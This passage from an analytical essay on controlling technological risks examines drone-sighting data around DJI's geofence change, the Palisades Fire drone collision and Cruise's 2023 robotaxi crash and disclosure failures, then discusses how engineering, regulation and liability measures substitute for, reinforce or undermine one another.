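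ASSURE predicted that DJI's change would increase incursions, but its data ended before the change. The FAA's counts of drone sightings near airports cover both periods. First-quarter sightings rose in 2025, which is consistent with that prediction, but fell back in 2026. *Q3 2025 UAS Trends* (Airspace Watch, 2025) gives 411 for the first quarter of 2025, about 25.6 per cent more than a year earlier, which implies about 327 in early 2024. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 320 for the first quarter of 2026, when DJI's warnings had been in place for a year. The spring figures were nearly level, at 617 in 2025 and 601 in 2026. The rise in early 2025 may have been partly due to widespread reports of mysterious drones over New Jersey that winter, which probably made people more likely to look for drones and report them.

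These figures cannot show whether DJI's change had any effect. They make a large and lasting rise in sightings unlikely, but changes in how many people fly drones or report them could hide a smaller one. Pilots often can't tell who made a drone, or even whether what they saw was a drone. In June 2026 a JetBlue crew reported hitting a drone near New York, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft. *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair* points out that sighting reports also leave out drones the crew doesn't see. DJI's change also did not reach every drone on the same day, because customers had to install the update.

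The best-known collision happened on 9 January 2025, four days before the change, when a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The aircraft landed safely. According to NBC Los Angeles, the drone pilot's lawyers said that he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* suggests that it may have failed because a drone receives new temporary restrictions only if it connects to the internet before the flight. Hunterbrook has ties to an investment firm, but the explanation is technically plausible. If it is right, the geofence was weakest in emergencies, when the restricted area had just been created. A pilot who expects the drone to stop him may also be less likely to check the map.

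Avitt (2026), in *Busy airspace*, an article for the US Forest Service, reports 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 over seven years. These figures are no better as evidence about DJI's change, since 184 of the 218 sightings came from two fires around Los Angeles that started before it. Avitt also describes what enforcement can achieve with enough resources. After the collision, the FBI and local authorities used equipment that detected a drone as soon as its pilot switched it on and located the pilot. They detected and intercepted 49 drones in one day, but the authorities cannot send such a team to every airport and fire. KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025) reports that the pilot in the collision received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and about $156,000 in restitution and fines.

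Avitt sorts the people who fly drones over fires into "criminal, careless or clueless". A geofence that blocks flight stops the clueless and most of the careless. The threat of prison may deter the careless, but only if they know the rule and expect the authorities to catch them. Campaigns such as the FAA's "Know Before You Fly", which try to build good habits among pilots, are most useful for the clueless. ASSURE found that the usual planning tools do not show heliports, so even a conscientious pilot may not know to avoid them. None of the three methods reliably stops a criminal, who can buy or build a drone without a geofence.

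The Independent reported that experts have urged the FAA to require geofencing from all manufacturers. Under this hybrid measure, geofencing would no longer depend on one company's goodwill. It would work better than DJI's old system only if it sent temporary restrictions to drones immediately and let firefighters and police unlock their own drones without delay.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

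Exponent, a consulting firm hired by Cruise, found that the software had wrongly registered the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after such a crash, because a car that blocks traffic can cause another collision. A safety measure therefore caused the second part of the woman's ordeal. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have realised something was wrong and would not have driven on without checking.

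Cruise told regulators that a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven only about 5 million miles, so test driving and a cautious expansion of the service probably would not have revealed the fault. Without waiting for a crash, engineers using Leveson's method would have started with a constraint such as "the car must not move while someone may be underneath", which would have led them to ask how the software could detect a person there. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after a crash of this kind.

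Social control depended on people knowing what the car had done. The day after the crash, Cruise staff played regulators a video of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the version it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's staff had meant the video to show the dragging, so nobody mentioned it aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. Cruise also left it out of its written reports to NHTSA and its statements to the press.

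The department obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the misrepresentation. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. The penalties came much later and totaled about $2.1 million. The California Public Utilities Commission, which had allowed the paid service to expand in the August before the suspension, fined the company $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and Cruise paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

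General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only reason. But the permit suspension had kept Cruise from carrying paying passengers while Waymo grew, and it did Cruise far more damage than the fines.

Each method worked only in part. The engineers had given the car brakes and a fallback, but no reliable way to detect a person underneath it. Regulators had allowed the service to grow without a test for this situation, then removed the cars from the road within two weeks of seeing the full video. The victim appears to have received compensation through liability, but the prospect of paying it had not led Cruise to find the fault. San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months and were right that the cars handled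 unusual situations badly, but their complaints were mostly about blocked streets. Journalists and the public at first had little information about the crash except Cruise's account.

That incomplete account caused a common-cause failure in social control. It weakened both regulation and public opposition, because regulators needed it to judge the danger and the public needed it to decide whether to object. A second regulator would add little protection if it watched the same shortened video. A law could require driverless cars to send their crash recordings directly to an independent body, so that no company employee had to decide what to show. This would also help victims, who would no longer have to get the evidence from the company they were suing.

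### Substituting, reinforcing and undermining

One method can replace another if it reduces the same risk by as much and is already working when the other stops. DJI's change doesn't meet the second condition where there are no Remote ID receivers, because the police there can't easily find the pilot.

How easily a rule can replace a technical barrier also depends on how many people control the machines. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that nuclear power and civil aviation have good safety records partly because a small number of technically competent organisations operate them. These organisations can build several layers of protection into their systems and learn from one another's failures. A robotaxi company resembles an airline in this respect, so a regulator can replace a technical barrier with an order to the company and check that the company obeys. No such company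 operates a million hobby drones, so a barrier inside each drone is much harder to replace with a rule.

Methods can reinforce one another when each makes up for a weakness in the other. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a building site where everyone must wear a helmet and sensors at the entrance to a dangerous area detect electronic tags in the helmets. The rule gives people a reason to wear helmets, and the sensors detect when someone has forgotten one. A law that required geofences would work similarly, because the geofence would enforce the airspace rules and the law would stop manufacturers from leaving it out. Regulation can also strengthen informal control. Neighbours can complain about a drone more effectively if the law requires it to broadcast its identity and they have a way to read the signal.

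The methods can also undermine one another. A weak standard can protect a company from liability if a court treats compliance as proof of care. A geofence can make a drone pilot less careful about obeying the law, as may have happened over the Palisades Fire. The most damaging conflict is that regulators need companies to report their failures but then penalise them for what they report. Aviation has partly solved this problem. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system can often avoid an FAA penalty.

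Companies need a similar reason to be honest. Suppose a robotaxi company would lose $50 million if it reported a serious fault, because the regulator would suspend its permit. If it hides the fault and the regulator finds out, it loses the same $50 million and pays a $2 million fine, roughly the total that Cruise paid. Hiding the fault is then cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 96 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, the fine would have to be more than $50 million for reporting to be cheaper.

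The regulator could instead impose a shorter suspension on companies that report a fault promptly. If reporting cost the company only $20 million, a one-half chance of discovery and the original $2 million fine would be enough to encourage it, because hiding the fault would cost $26 million on average. The shorter suspension would have to last until the company had repaired the fault. Otherwise, the regulator would learn about the fault but leave people on the road exposed to it.
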